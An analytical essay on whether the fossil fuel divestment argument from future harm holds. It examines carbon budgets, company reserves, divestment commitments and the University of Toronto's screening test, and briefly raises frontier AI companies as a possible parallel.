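# The fossil fuel divestment argument from future harm, and whether it applies to AI companies

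## What does the fossil fuel divestment campaign argue?

Divestment means selling a company's shares or bonds, or refusing to buy them, for moral reasons. The fossil fuel divestment campaign asks universities, churches, pension funds, cities and foundations to divest from producers of coal, oil and gas. Its main argument is that these companies plan to extract far more carbon than people can safely burn, and that most of the harm will fall on people who are young today or not yet born.

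Definitions of divestment vary a little. In *Divestment*, their 2020 report to the University of Cambridge, Quigley, Bugden and Odgers count a sale as divestment if the reasons for it are at least partly non-financial. Those reasons can be political or reputational as well as moral.

### How the campaign began

The campaign started at Swarthmore College, near Philadelphia, after students visited West Virginia and saw mountaintop removal, in which companies blast away a summit to mine the coal beneath. The group they formed, Swarthmore Mountain Justice, dates its campaign to October 2010, but WHYY's *Students waiting for change where the divestment movement was born* and *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), a study of investor campaigns against global risks, both give 2011. The students borrowed the tactic from the 1980s campaign against apartheid in South Africa,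 according to Swat Divest (2018), and asked the college to sell its holdings in the "sordid sixteen", a group of US coal, oil and gas companies with bad records on human rights and the environment. So at this stage the students were objecting to things the companies had already done.

Bill McKibben, a writer and the founder of the climate group 350.org, argued that the fossil fuel industry's business was itself the problem. His group had spent years lobbying governments. *Divestment and the City*, a report for the City of Toronto by Cinnamon and Sánchez Casillas, describes how the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference led the group's activists to target the industry instead. In 2012 *Rolling Stone* published McKibben's *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math*, which popularised a calculation by Carbon Tracker, a group of financial analysts and environmentalists in London. According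 to the calculation, the world's fossil fuel reserves held about five times as much carbon as people could burn with a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. McKibben quoted the author Naomi Klein on what this meant for the industry. She said that many companies underpay workers or run sweatshops, and campaigners press them to stop, but with fossil fuel companies "wrecking the planet is their business model".

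Dozens of American campuses had campaigns within about a year. Nine colleges and universities made some kind of commitment in 2012 and 2013, and 14 had refused by the end of 2013. 350.org asked each institution to freeze new investment in fossil fuel companies immediately, sell its existing shares and bonds in them within five years, and stop accepting sponsorship from the industry.

### Who has committed, and to what

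The advocacy group Stand.earth keeps the list of commitments in its Divestment Database, which had 1,731 entries in August 2026. In CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025), Stand.earth explained that the dollar figure usually given with the count, then $40.76 trillion, was the total assets managed by the 1,667 institutions on the list at the time. The amount they had taken out of fossil fuels must be much smaller. The total has nearly stopped growing. Kemp and colleagues give 1,508 institutions and $40.43 trillion for 2022, so 159 more institutions added only about $0.33 trillion. Either the recent arrivals are mostly small or Stand.earth has not updated the asset values of the older ones.

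"Committed" covers five different things. The definitions below are 350.org's, as Cinnamon and Sánchez Casillas report them, and the examples come from the database.

| Type | What the institution has promised | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil Free | It holds no fossil fuel investments and will not buy any | 350.org |
| Full | It will sell its holdings in coal, oil and gas companies | Hampshire College |
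| Partial | It will sell some classes of asset, such as domestic shares | AustralianSuper |
| Coal and Tar Sands Only | It will sell coal and tar sands companies | London School of Economics |
| Coal Only | It will sell coal companies | CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees |

An institution in the top row may never have sold anything. The list includes campaign groups, parish churches and what look like family pension funds in Australia, and each counts as one institution, just as CalPERS does. A few names, such as the Methodist Church in Ireland, seem to appear twice. Cambridge was already on the list in May 2020 because it had blacklisted coal and tar sands. Yet at the end of 2019 its endowment fund still had 2.8% of its money in fossil fuel companies, and the university was still arguing about whether to divest.

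Cinnamon and Sánchez Casillas found that, of eight large cities, some were selling particular pension holdings over several years, while others had sold nothing and had only ruled out future purchases. They called the press coverage "overhyped". The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Credible climate financing and fossil fuel phase-out commitments are possible but remain marginal* describes such commitments among 400 of the most influential financial institutions. I think the headline number is better evidence of how many institutions have publicly accepted some part of the case than of how much money has moved.

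### The moral argument in five premises

The argument in McKibben's magazine essay can be divided into five premises and a conclusion.

1. Emissions beyond a certain limit gravely harm people, many of them not yet born.
2. The fossil fuel industry's reserves and plans exceed that limit.
3. The companies know this and cannot or will not change.
4. The benefits of carrying out the plans do not justify the harm.
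5. Investors ought not to own, fund or profit from such a plan.

Therefore investors ought to divest from fossil fuel companies.

Premise 3 explains why the campaign asks investors to sell. If a company would change its plans under pressure from shareholders, an investor who objected to those plans would have good reason to keep the shares and vote. McKibben argued that the companies would not change, citing their spending and their retreat from alternatives. Exxon planned to spend $37 billion a year through 2016 on exploration and other projects. Shell shut down its solar and wind work in 2009, and BP closed its solar division two years later. McKibben also argued that the companies had a financial motive to resist change, because the market values them on the assumption that they will sell their reserves. A chief executive who accepted the limit would be writing off most of what the company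 owns.

Campaigners have argued least for premise 4, and critics often attack it. *Forum*, a set of essays by McKibben, Ridley and others that the National Association of Scholars printed with its own critique of the campaign, presents both sides. Matt Ridley, a science writer who declares a commercial relationship with a coal company, points out that fossil fuels make fertiliser, move goods, generate cheap electricity and replace the wood fires that poison people indoors. He argues that the poor would suffer most if the world gave up fossil fuels abruptly.

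That is a serious objection to stopping at once. But premise 4 covers only extraction beyond the limit, so a reader could accept every benefit Ridley lists and still doubt that the last four-fifths of the reserves are worth burning. McKibben defends the premise by arguing that people can get the energy in other ways, and that most people would be better off if governments taxed carbon and paid the proceeds back to citizens. Ridley also rejects premise 1, because he thinks warming might begin to do net harm at roughly 2°C but would be far from catastrophic there, and premise 2, because he thinks the climate responds less strongly to carbon dioxide than it does in the standard models.

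Premise 5 extends the argument from the companies to their shareholders. The campaign's slogan is a version of it: "if it's wrong to wreck the climate, it's wrong to profit from that wreckage". McKibben added a version for universities, arguing that their endowments pay for students' education with investments that will spoil the world in which those students hope to use it. The premise combines three things an investor might do wrong, which are owning part of the company, profiting from it, and funding it. An investor can do the first two without the third, because buying Exxon shares from another investor gives Exxon no money.

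None of the five premises is a prediction about what selling the shares will achieve. McKibben makes that prediction in a separate, strategic argument. He told WHYY that no one expects Swarthmore to bankrupt Exxon by selling, and that the aim is to bankrupt the companies politically. A critic who calls divestment a hollow gesture is responding to the strategic argument, and still has to explain why an investor may own and profit from the plan.

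### The financial argument

Campaigners also tell investors that fossil fuel shares are a bad investment. If governments hold warming below 2°C, companies will have to leave most of their reserves in the ground, and shares priced as if those reserves will be sold are overvalued. Analysts call this overvaluation a "carbon bubble" and the unsaleable reserves "stranded assets". McKibben cited an estimate by John Fullerton, a former managing director at JP Morgan, that keeping 80% of the reserves underground would mean writing off about $20 trillion.

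Supporters usually combine the moral and financial arguments. *The Future of Divestment* (Gransaull, Austin and colleagues, 2022) describes a mix of both across the movement. When CleanTechnica asked Stand.earth why institutions should divest, its spokesperson cited volatility and poor returns before the climate. Student campaigners at the University of Pennsylvania separated the arguments in their *Proposal for Coal and Tar Sands Divestment* (FFP, 2018), which has one part on "social injury" and another on financial justification. They were right to do so, because an investor can accept either argument and reject the other.

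Suppose two trustees of a pension fund both vote to sell its shares in a coal company. Anna expects governments to tax carbon heavily within ten years, so she thinks the market has overpriced the company. She sees nothing wrong in owning the shares and would buy them back if they became cheap enough. Ben expects governments to do nothing. He thinks the company will sell all its coal and pay good dividends for decades, and this is why he wants the fund to have no part in it. If the carbon tax then starts to look unlikely, Anna will change her vote, while Ben will feel more strongly about his.

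The two arguments therefore depend on opposite outcomes, because investors lose money if the companies' plans fail and the grave harm comes if the plans succeed. McKibben conceded that the bubble might never burst, in which case "investors will do fine" and the planet will not. He put his hopes in moral outrage because he doubted that self-interest would be enough.

Past returns only modestly support the financial argument. Quigley and her co-authors found little evidence that a global portfolio without fossil fuels would do worse than one with them. Kemp and colleagues, reviewing much the same studies, report little difference in either direction. These findings counter trustees' fear that divestment must cost them money, but they give Anna no reason to sell.

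Divestment costs some investors money. Cambridge invests through outside managers, and its Investment Office estimated that full divestment would force it to abandon that model and lose about £40 million a year. Critics of the model might well dispute that estimate, but if it was right, there was a financial argument against selling, and the case for divestment had to rest on moral grounds alone. Cambridge later decided to divest, and Kemp and colleagues, who include Quigley, give her work part of the credit.

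### How the case differs from apartheid and tobacco

McKibben cited the campaign against apartheid as proof that divestment could work. By his count, 155 campuses, more than 80 cities and 25 states took action against companies tied to South Africa. But apartheid was already doing harm, so recognizing that harm didn't require a forecast. The companies could also withdraw without giving up their main business. Kemp and colleagues list Exxon Mobil, IBM, Ford and General Motors among the firms that left South Africa under pressure from student protests, and an oil company that left could still sell oil everywhere else.

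Tobacco is a closer comparison because the product itself does the damage. But cigarettes had already killed a great many smokers by the time investors began to sell tobacco shares, and the case against the companies rested on those deaths. Gransaull and colleagues, drawing on the geographer Sarah Knuth, note that fossil fuels also differ from tobacco because the world needs something to replace them before it can do without them. Ridley, arguing against divestment, similarly says that tobacco, like apartheid, brought no health benefits to weigh against its harms.

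The divestment campaign also cites harm already done. McKibben opened his essay with wildfires and broken heat records, and the Pennsylvania students listed local damage from tar sands and the industry's political lobbying as separate injuries. An investor could divest over these alone, and the case would then look much like the one against tobacco. Since 2012, however, the main charge has been about the harm the companies will cause if they carry out their stated plans. The companies can therefore reply, as cigarette makers could not, that their plans may change, that governments may block them, or that the harm may be smaller than scientists expect.

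The Don't Bank on the Bomb campaign, which asks investors to drop the makers of nuclear weapons, also concerns future harm. But those companies fulfill their contracts by delivering the weapons, and the catastrophe comes only if a government uses the weapons, whereas an oil company's plan requires customers to burn the oil.

This makes fossil fuel divestment the closest precedent for a charge against frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The gravest harm that critics fear from AI also lies in the future and would result from the companies building what they plan to build. Kemp and colleagues already name advanced AI among the possible next targets for investor campaigns.

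## How does a carbon budget show that the industry's plans are unsafe?

A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated temperature. The second premise of the divestment argument rests on comparing this budget with the emissions from burning the coal, oil and gas that companies and governments own and expect to sell. If those emissions would be much larger than the budget, the owners cannot sell all their fuel without breaking the temperature limit.

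### How scientists calculate the budget

Warming rises nearly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so a tonne emitted in 1950 has about the same effect as one emitted in 2030. The best estimate is that every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billions of tonnes) adds about 0.45°C, and the world emitted about 42 Gt in 2025. A limit on temperature therefore implies a limit on total emissions, and subtracting past emissions from that limit leaves the carbon budget.

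In practice scientists work out how much warming is left before the limit and convert it into tonnes:

$$B = \frac{L - W - N - Z}{R} - E - F$$

- *B* is the remaining budget, in Gt of carbon dioxide.
- *L* is the temperature limit, measured from the average for 1850–1900.
- *W* is the warming that people have already caused, averaged over the latest ten years.
- *N* is the further warming to expect from everything except carbon dioxide, such as methane and the loss of sulphur pollution, which cools the planet.
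- *Z* is the warming still to come from past carbon dioxide once emissions stop. The central estimate is zero.
- *R* is the warming per Gt of carbon dioxide.
- *E* is what people have emitted since the middle of the ten years behind *W*.
- *F* is an allowance for feedbacks that the other terms miss, such as carbon dioxide from thawing permafrost.

People had caused an average of 1.24°C of warming over 2016–2025, and other gases and particles should add 0.10°C, so a 1.5°C limit leaves 0.16°C for further warming from CO2. At 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt of CO2, that allows about 356 Gt. Subtracting the 213 Gt emitted from the middle of that decade to the start of 2026, and 7 Gt for feedbacks, leaves about 136 Gt. The published estimate is 130 Gt, presumably because the scientists used less rounded inputs. At the 2025 rate of emissions, that budget would last about three years.

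With so little left, small errors matter. If past warming were 0.05°C higher, the same calculation would give about 24 Gt. Scientists also re-estimate the terms every year, so the budget does not fall steadily. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives the yearly figures of the Indicators of Global Climate Change, an initiative by an international group of scientists. Their estimate for 1.5°C was 130 Gt, the same as a year earlier. The world had emitted another 42 Gt since then, but warming had risen less than the scientists expected, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

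The budget for 2°C is 1,050 Gt, so the same errors matter much less there. (Putting 2°C into the sum above gives nearly 1,250 Gt. The published figure is lower because the allowances for other gases and for feedbacks grow with the limit.)

### McKibben's figures

McKibben took his two main numbers from Carbon Tracker's *Unburnable Carbon* (2011). The first was 565 Gt, which *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math* presented as the amount people could emit by 2050 with "some reasonable hope" of staying below 2°C. Carbon Tracker started from a calculation by the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, that the world could emit 886 Gt between 2000 and 2050 with a 20% chance of exceeding 2°C. "Reasonable hope" therefore meant an 80% chance. Carbon Tracker then subtracted the first decade's emissions, 282 Gt from fossil fuels and 39 Gt from changes in land use (mainly deforestation),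 to get 565 Gt. The budget stopped at 2050, whereas current budgets cover all emissions until net zero.

The second number, 2,795 Gt, is the amount of carbon dioxide that burning all the world's proven reserves would release. Coal accounts for 65% of it, oil 22% and gas 13%. Dividing 2,795 by 565 gives 4.9, the basis for McKibben's claim that the reserves were five times too large and that 80% of them had to stay underground.

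By the formula above, emitting 2,795 Gt would add about 1.3°C to the roughly 1°C of warming that people had caused by 2011, and other gases and deforestation would add something more. Emitting five times the budget would therefore not cause five times the warming, although McKibben wrote in a 2016 article on ZNetwork that if energy companies burned everything they had claimed, "the planet would cook five times over". The 1.3°C is a central estimate, and the planet may warm considerably more per tonne. The 565 Gt budget is so small because it allows for this and has to keep warming below 2°C in four cases out of five.

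Most of the reserves do not belong to companies whose shares a university could sell. Carbon Tracker calculated that the 100 largest listed coal companies and the 100 largest listed oil and gas companies held 745 Gt, a little over a quarter of the total. States, state firms and privately owned firms hold most of the rest. McKibben acknowledged this by including countries such as Venezuela and Kuwait, which he said "act like fossil-fuel companies".

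Carbon Tracker pointed out that even the listed companies' 745 Gt exceeded the budget by 180 Gt. That result depends on the chosen chance of staying below 2°C. Today's budget for a 50% chance would cover all 745 Gt if nobody else burned anything. But nobody expects states to stop producing, so some rule has to divide the budget among producers. Carbon Tracker assumed that every producer could burn one-fifth of its reserves, which left the listed companies 149 Gt. That assumption is too simple for judging any single company.

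### How later studies changed the claim

In 2013, Carbon Tracker's *Unburnable Carbon 2* used more generous assumptions and raised the budget to 2050 to 900 Gt for an 80% chance of staying below 2°C, or 1,075 Gt for a 50% chance. The reserves in the first report were about five times the original budget, but they are about three times the 900 Gt budget and 2.6 times the 1,075 Gt budget. Most of the carbon still has to stay in the ground, but a good part of the "five times" figure came from the original assumptions.

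In *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2015), Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins, energy researchers at University College London, examined which fuels should stay in the ground. They used a model of the world's energy system that finds the cheapest way to meet demand within a carbon budget. They set the budget at about 1,100 Gt of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050, for at least a 50% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. In the model, a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and over 80% of coal reserves were still unused in 2050. Coal had the largest unused share because it releases the most carbon dioxide per unit of energy and has cheaper substitutes.

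*Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5 °C world* (Welsby, Price and colleagues, 2021) repeated the calculation for a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. It found that nearly 60% of the oil and gas and 90% of the coal would have to stay in the ground until 2050, and that oil and gas production would have to fall by about 3% a year.

When these shares are weighted by the carbon in each fuel, using Carbon Tracker's counts, roughly two-thirds of the carbon stays underground in the 2°C study and four-fifths in the 1.5°C study. McKibben's 80% therefore still holds, but for a stricter limit and with a lower chance of staying within it than he had in mind. It is also an average across fuels that differ. An investor who accepts the 2°C results has a strong case against almost any company that plans to keep mining coal for decades, but a weaker one against a company that owns mostly oil, since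 two-thirds of oil reserves fit within the budget.

### How much is left, and at what odds

Two groups of scientists publish a new carbon budget each year. The Global Carbon Project (2025) estimated that from January 2026 people could emit 170 Gt of CO2 and still limit warming to 1.5°C, with budgets of 525 Gt for 1.7°C and 1,055 Gt for 2°C. The Indicators of Global Climate Change team estimated 130, 500 and 1,050 Gt for the same limits. Their estimates differ by about one year's emissions for 1.5°C and very little for 2°C. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the 1.5°C budget at 150 Gt, less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

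Those figures are all for a 50% chance of staying within the temperature limit. The table gives the Indicators team's budgets for other probabilities, counted from the start of 2026. The last column shows how many years the 2°C budget would last if emissions stayed at the 2025 level of 42 Gt a year.

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C (Gt) | 1.7°C (Gt) | 2°C (Gt) | Years left for 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
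| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 | 43 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 | 25 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 | 20 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 | 14 |

Climate science supplies the figures in this table, but choosing a row also requires a judgement about how much risk one group may impose on another. Anyone who quotes a single budget has already made that judgement. Raising the chance of staying below 2°C from 50% to 83% cuts the budget by 360 Gt, more than eight years of emissions at the current rate. Keeping the larger budget means accepting an even chance that the world passes 2°C. Most of the people who would benefit from the extra fuel are alive now, but many of those who would live with the extra warming are not yet born.

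The percentages also somewhat understate the uncertainty, because they include uncertainty about *R*, the warming per tonne, but not about other gases or delayed warming from past emissions. The budgets could be about 200 Gt larger or smaller depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants. For low warming limits and high chances of success, adding these uncertainties makes the budget negative, which would mean the world has already emitted too much and would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

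Fossil fuel reserves exceed the 2°C budget at any odds a cautious person would accept, so the claim doesn't depend on campaigners choosing odds that suit them. Since Carbon Tracker counted 2,795 Gt in reserves, the world has burned a little over 500 Gt. Even if nobody had found any new coal, oil or gas since then, about 2,250 Gt would remain. That is more than the 1,800 Gt budget in the top row of the table, which gives the world only about a one-in-six chance of staying below 2°C.

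The conclusion does depend on the 2°C limit, which governments chose at Copenhagen in 2009 and which people have criticized as both too loose and too strict. McKibben quoted James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, who called the target "a prescription for long-term disaster". Ridley expects warming to begin doing net harm only at about 2°C. Burning another 2,250 Gt would, on the central estimate, take warming from about 1.4°C to about 2.4°C, before counting other gases and deforestation. Someone who thinks 2.5°C would be tolerable can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, because they dispute the first premise, that emissions beyond the limit gravely harm people.

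People also have to decide how much of the budget to leave for later generations. In *Climate Justice in a Carbon Budget*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon considers the proposal to divide the remaining carbon equally among everyone now alive. The living could then use all of it, leaving later people none to meet their own needs. If those later people also need carbon-based energy, and there are very many of them, a fair share for each person today is below zero. McKinnon concludes that anyone who wants equal shares but still wants to emit something now must help develop carbon-free energy sources for later people. Her argument is relevant to the industry's plans because companies that keep customers dependent on oil use up the budget and also leave later people needing more of it.

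### What happens when the 1.5°C budget runs out?

The 1.5°C budget is nearly gone. The budget for an 83% chance of staying below that limit was due to run out during 2026. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the Global Carbon Project's annual study, said in Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) that keeping warming below 1.5°C was "no longer plausible". According to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026), the United Nations declared in September 2026 that the world would miss the target within years.

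Once the 1.5°C budget reaches zero, every plan to produce fossil fuel exceeds it, so investors can no longer use it to decide which companies to divest from. A company that is closing its wells over 15 years exceeds the budget, as does one that is drilling new wells, and so does a hospital that runs a diesel generator. The companies can also argue that the world can no longer stay within the limit, so their plans would not be what breaks it.

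Campaigners can reply that the danger does not suddenly jump at 1.5°C. McKinnon bases her paper on a list of facts from the climate scientists Reto Knutti and Joeri Rogelj, including the fact that every tonne emitted causes further warming. At 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, another 100 Gt adds about 0.05°C whether the world is at 1.4°C or 1.9°C. On this view, the limit was always just a convenient marker, and a plan to emit several hundred more gigatonnes is objectionable because of the warming it adds. This is probably the better form of the argument, but campaigners who use it can no longer rely on the simple charge that the industry plans to exceed a limit. They have to show that the added warming does more harm than the fuel does good.

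A second reply is to use the 2°C limit instead. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming "well below" 2°C as well as to pursue 1.5°C, so campaigners did not invent the higher limit after the world passed the lower one. This matters because companies would be right not to take the limits seriously if campaigners adopted a new one every time the world passed one. The 2°C limit also still distinguishes between companies, because its budget allows some production but not all of it.

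Some governments and scientists now discuss overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5°C and later comes back down. To bring it down, people would have to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. If the overshoot is small, removing a tonne probably undoes about as much warming as emitting it caused, but some models suggest that this does not hold for larger amounts. Every extra year of fossil fuel production therefore leaves future generations with more carbon dioxide to remove and less certainty that removing it will reverse the warming.

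### Objections to the comparison

Critics object that a company can own reserves without planning to extract them by any particular date, since a reserve is just fuel that its owner could extract profitably. Coal makes up most of the 2,795 Gt, and mining it all at the present rate would take more than a century. So the size of the reserves is a poor guide to how much companies will burn by 2050.

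The objection is partly right, and campaigners improved their case in response. In the 2016 article, McKibben counted the fuel in mines and wells already in operation instead of reserves. Oil Change International, a campaign group in Washington, had bought data from the consultants Rystad and found that these mines and wells held 942 Gt. The budget at the time was 800 Gt for a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C and 353 Gt for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Owners have already paid to open these mines and wells, so the fuel in them is much closer to a plan than the coal in an untouched seam is.

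But burning the fuel in the operating mines and wells would use about 1.2 times the 2°C budget rather than five times, and it probably wouldn't exceed a budget that gives an even chance of staying below 2°C. Today that budget is about 22% larger than the budget for a two-thirds chance. If the same was true in 2016, the even-chance budget was about 977 Gt, enough to burn everything in those mines and wells. However, deforestation also uses up part of any budget. The Global Carbon Project expects people to emit 43.3 Gt in 2026, including 5.1 Gt from changes in land use.

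The 2016 figures best support a case against expansion. Stephen Kretzmann, then the director of Oil Change International, argued that companies could let existing fields run down, which alone would halve oil use by 2033, but he objected to digging more. Companies spent $674 billion on finding and developing new reserves in 2012, according to CCCEP's *$674 billion annual spend on 'unburnable' fossil fuel assets* (2013). McKibben wrote that operating mines and wells in the United States held 86 Gt in 2016, and that planned wells and fracking sites would add another 51 Gt.

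The *Production Gap Report* (2025), from the Stockholm Environment Institute, Climate Analytics and the International Institute for Sustainable Development, gives the most direct answer by comparing the limit with the combined plans and projections of 20 large producer countries. Together, governments expect to produce 120% more fossil fuel in 2030 than would be consistent with 1.5°C, and 77% more than would be consistent with 2°C. These figures don't assume that all reserves will be extracted. Because they describe governments' plans, which include the output of state firms, they support the premise for the industry as a whole but don't show how far each listed company exceeds its share.

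Another objection is that demand decides how much fuel people burn, so if people want less oil, companies will produce less whatever they plan today. The events of 2026 suggest that supply matters too. The war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, crude prices soared, and the Global Carbon Project expects emissions from oil to fall by 1.9% over the year. But the effect was small for such a large shock, coal emissions rose by 0.6%, and Corinne Le Quéré, one of the project's scientists, expects a rebound when the tension ends. Demand was also changing, as solar and wind power and electric vehicles met two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy use.

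Supply and demand both matter, but the premise is about what happens if the companies' plans succeed. If drivers switch to electric cars quickly enough, an oil company will fail to sell its oil and the world may stay within the budget. The company still planned to sell that oil, and its plan would have caused the warming if customers had kept buying. The objection is stronger when the question is how to divide the blame between the company and its customers.

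Finally, engineers could capture carbon dioxide at the chimney and store it underground, or remove it from the air afterwards. Either technique would let people burn more, because the budget limits what stays in the atmosphere. Carbon Tracker allowed for this when it said that only a fifth of the reserves could be burned "unabated", and McKinnon writes that the surplus carbon must remain in the ground "or be sequestered". The objection is reasonable in principle, but its strength depends on how much carbon dioxide people can store in practice.

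McGlade and Ekins ran their 2°C model with and without carbon capture at the chimney. Without it, the share of coal left unused rose from 82% to 88%, gas from 49% to 52%, and oil from 33% to 35%. Capture made little difference before 2050 because it is expensive and slow to build.

Removal from the air is at a far earlier stage. The Global Carbon Project calculates that new methods of removal, a category that excludes planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions each year, or about two million tonnes. If the world burned the 2,250 Gt that remained of Carbon Tracker's reserves, it would have to capture or remove 1,200 Gt to keep to the even-odds budget for 2°C. Spread over 50 years, that is 24 Gt a year, more than ten thousand times what the new methods remove now. Planting trees does more, but over the past decade new forests have offset only about half of the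 emissions from permanent deforestation. If a company relies on future removal to make its plan safe and the removal industry fails to grow, the carbon dioxide will already be in the air.

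## When is one company's business model incompatible with the limit?

A company's business model is incompatible with a limit set to prevent grave harm if its plan, carried out as stated, would break the limit, and the company cannot or will not give the plan up. The fossil fuel industry as a whole owns far more carbon than the 2°C budget allows, but no single company does, so comparing the world's reserves with the budget does not show that any particular company's business model is incompatible. Each company can truthfully say that the world could burn all of that company's fuel and stay below 2°C if the other companies left theirs in the ground.

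### Dividing the excess among companies

Suppose the carbon budget is 100 Gt and ten firms each own fuel that would emit 50 Gt, for a total of five times the budget. Any one firm could sell all its fuel and use only half the budget. Two firms would use it up and a third would exceed it, but the third differs from the other two only in having sold its fuel later. Deciding whose plan is at fault requires a rule for dividing the 100 Gt.

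| Rule | What the ten firms may sell | Whose plan breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 Gt each | Any firm that plans to sell more than a fifth of its reserves |
| Cheapest fuel first | 50 Gt each for the two firms with the cheapest fuel, nothing for the rest | The eight firms with dearer fuel |
| No new fields | Whatever is in the fields each firm has already opened | Any firm that opens another field |

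Real firms differ in size, so the usual version of equal shares gives each company a share of the budget in proportion to its reserves, as Carbon Tracker did. Every company's reserves then exceed its share by the same ratio. *Equitably Ending the Fossil Fuel Era*, by the philosopher Lenferna (2019), cites an estimate that the 200 largest listed companies own over six times what they could burn under a proportionate share of the 2°C budget. This estimate describes the industry as a whole, so a trustee can't use it to decide which of the 200 to sell. The rule also rewards exploration. If one of the ten firms finds another 50 Gt, its share rises from 10 Gt to about 18 Gt, and the others drop to about 9 Gt each.

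Selling the cheapest fuel first would meet the world's demand for energy at the lowest cost, and McGlade and Ekins used roughly this rule in their model. The rule distinguishes between companies, because it leaves expensive fuels such as Arctic oil in the ground. But it gives the carbon budget to whoever happens to own cheap oil. A poor country with expensive oil would get nothing, while the Gulf states could go on selling for decades.

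An investor can apply the rule against new fields to one company's decisions without knowing what the other nine are doing. But the rule favours firms that drilled early, and it keeps the world within the limit only if the carbon in the fields already open fits the budget. It may not, since the mines and wells operating in 2016 already held far more carbon than the 1.5°C budget of the time. Lenferna notes that more than 300 civil society groups have signed the Lofoten Declaration, which calls for many existing projects to close "faster than their natural decline".

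The choice between these rules is partly a question of fairness, and people will keep disagreeing about it. But some companies fail all three, such as one that is opening new fields of expensive oil and plans to extract and sell all its reserves.

Another way to judge a company, which doesn't require dividing the budget, is by the future its profits depend on. Lenferna cites a 2017 analysis according to which Shell and BP had built their business models around 5°C of warming by 2100, although both companies said they supported the Paris Agreement. An insurer that prepares for 4°C is being prudent, so expecting warming is not wrong in itself. But when an oil company approves a field that will make money only if the world keeps buying oil at a rate that breaks the limit, its plan is incompatible with the limit, whatever its competitors do. This test seems the best answer to the logical gap,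 but outsiders rarely see the price forecasts they would need to apply it, and oil that is very cheap to produce would pass because it makes money in almost any future.

### The University of Toronto's test

In March 2014 a student group, Toronto350, petitioned the University of Toronto to sell its direct holdings in the 200 companies with the largest fossil fuel reserves. The university's president, Meric Gertler, appointed a committee of seven professors, a student, an alumnus and an administrator. In December 2015, three days after governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the committee rejected the students' list and proposed a way of sorting the companies instead, in *Report of the President's Advisory Committee on Divestment from Fossil Fuels* (Karney, Burns and colleagues, 2015).

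University policy allowed divestment over "social injury", meaning harm that a company's activities do to consumers, employees or other people, especially if the company breaks or frustrates laws that protect health, safety or basic freedoms. The committee reasoned in three steps:

1. Every fossil fuel company does some social injury, both by extracting fuel and by promoting its use.
2. Some of this activity gives society indispensable benefits that people cannot at present reasonably get in any other way. The university should not divest over it.
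3. Some companies "blatantly disregard" the international effort to limit warming to 1.5°C. The university should sell its direct holdings in them and buy no more.

The committee suggested that a company shows blatant disregard if it does any of the following:

- It earns more than 10% of its revenue from "non-conventional or aggressive extraction", such as open-pit mining of Canadian tar sands, Arctic drilling, or mining coal for power stations in Canada and the United States.
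- It knowingly spreads disinformation about climate science, or distorts science or public policy to delay regulation.
- It earns more than 10% of its revenue from mining coal for power generation or, if it is a Canadian or American power company, from coal-fired plants.

Seven companies appeared to meet these criteria. The committee named ConocoPhillips for its Arctic plans, ExxonMobil for allegedly funding disinformation, and Peabody, Arch Coal, Alpha Natural Resources, Cloud Peak and Westmoreland for mining coal. It wanted the university to repeat the assessment every year and publish the results, so that a company that no longer met the criteria could become eligible for investment again.

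The committee refused to condemn the whole industry because it regarded selling shares over some behaviour as a declaration that the behaviour should be eliminated. It thought an institution that only wanted less of the behaviour should not divest. The university could make that declaration about apartheid in 1980 and tobacco in 2007, but not about fossil fuels while hospitals relied on diesel generators for emergencies and a former Indian environment minister expected coal to supply half his country's power in 25 years' time, even with the most aggressive programmes for alternatives.

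The committee used studies of which fuels should stay in the ground to decide which extraction was unacceptable. McGlade and Ekins had found that 85% of Canada's 48 billion barrels of bitumen, the heavy oil in tar sands, was unburnable under a 2°C limit, and a commentary on their work classed all Arctic resources as unburnable too. The committee was therefore in effect applying the rule that the cheapest fuels should be used first. But those findings were for 2°C, not 1.5°C. The committee also gave 1,000 Gt as the budget for 1.5°C, whereas Lenferna gives about that figure for a 75% chance of staying below 2°C. The test is therefore more lenient than its wording suggests, and a real 1.5°C limit would have ruled out more companies.

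The 10% threshold is a weakness too, because it measures how much a company depends on an activity rather than how much damage the company does. A company with $200 billion in revenue could earn $18 billion from tar sands and pass, while one that earned $1 billion, all of it from tar sands, would fail. The disinformation criterion also doesn't identify a plan that breaks the limit, since ExxonMobil could have stopped any funding of disinformation and kept drilling the same wells. The committee left the university to define "aggressive" and conceded that this might be difficult. Its test works best for coal, where the budgets leave the least room for argument.

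### Do people need the fuel?

In its second step, the committee excuses companies whose benefits are indispensable, and Ridley's warning about what the poor would lose is a reason to take this exception seriously. The committee quoted Tanzania's energy minister, who said that Africans should not even be discussing whether to use coal.

The political philosopher Darrel Moellendorf raises a version of this concern. Under his Anti-Poverty Principle, which Lenferna quotes, policies should not make poor people bear the costs of climate change or climate policy if those costs make it harder to end poverty and another policy would spare them. Moellendorf favours a 2°C target because he thinks a 1.5°C target might violate this principle, since it could raise energy prices and even cause a recession.

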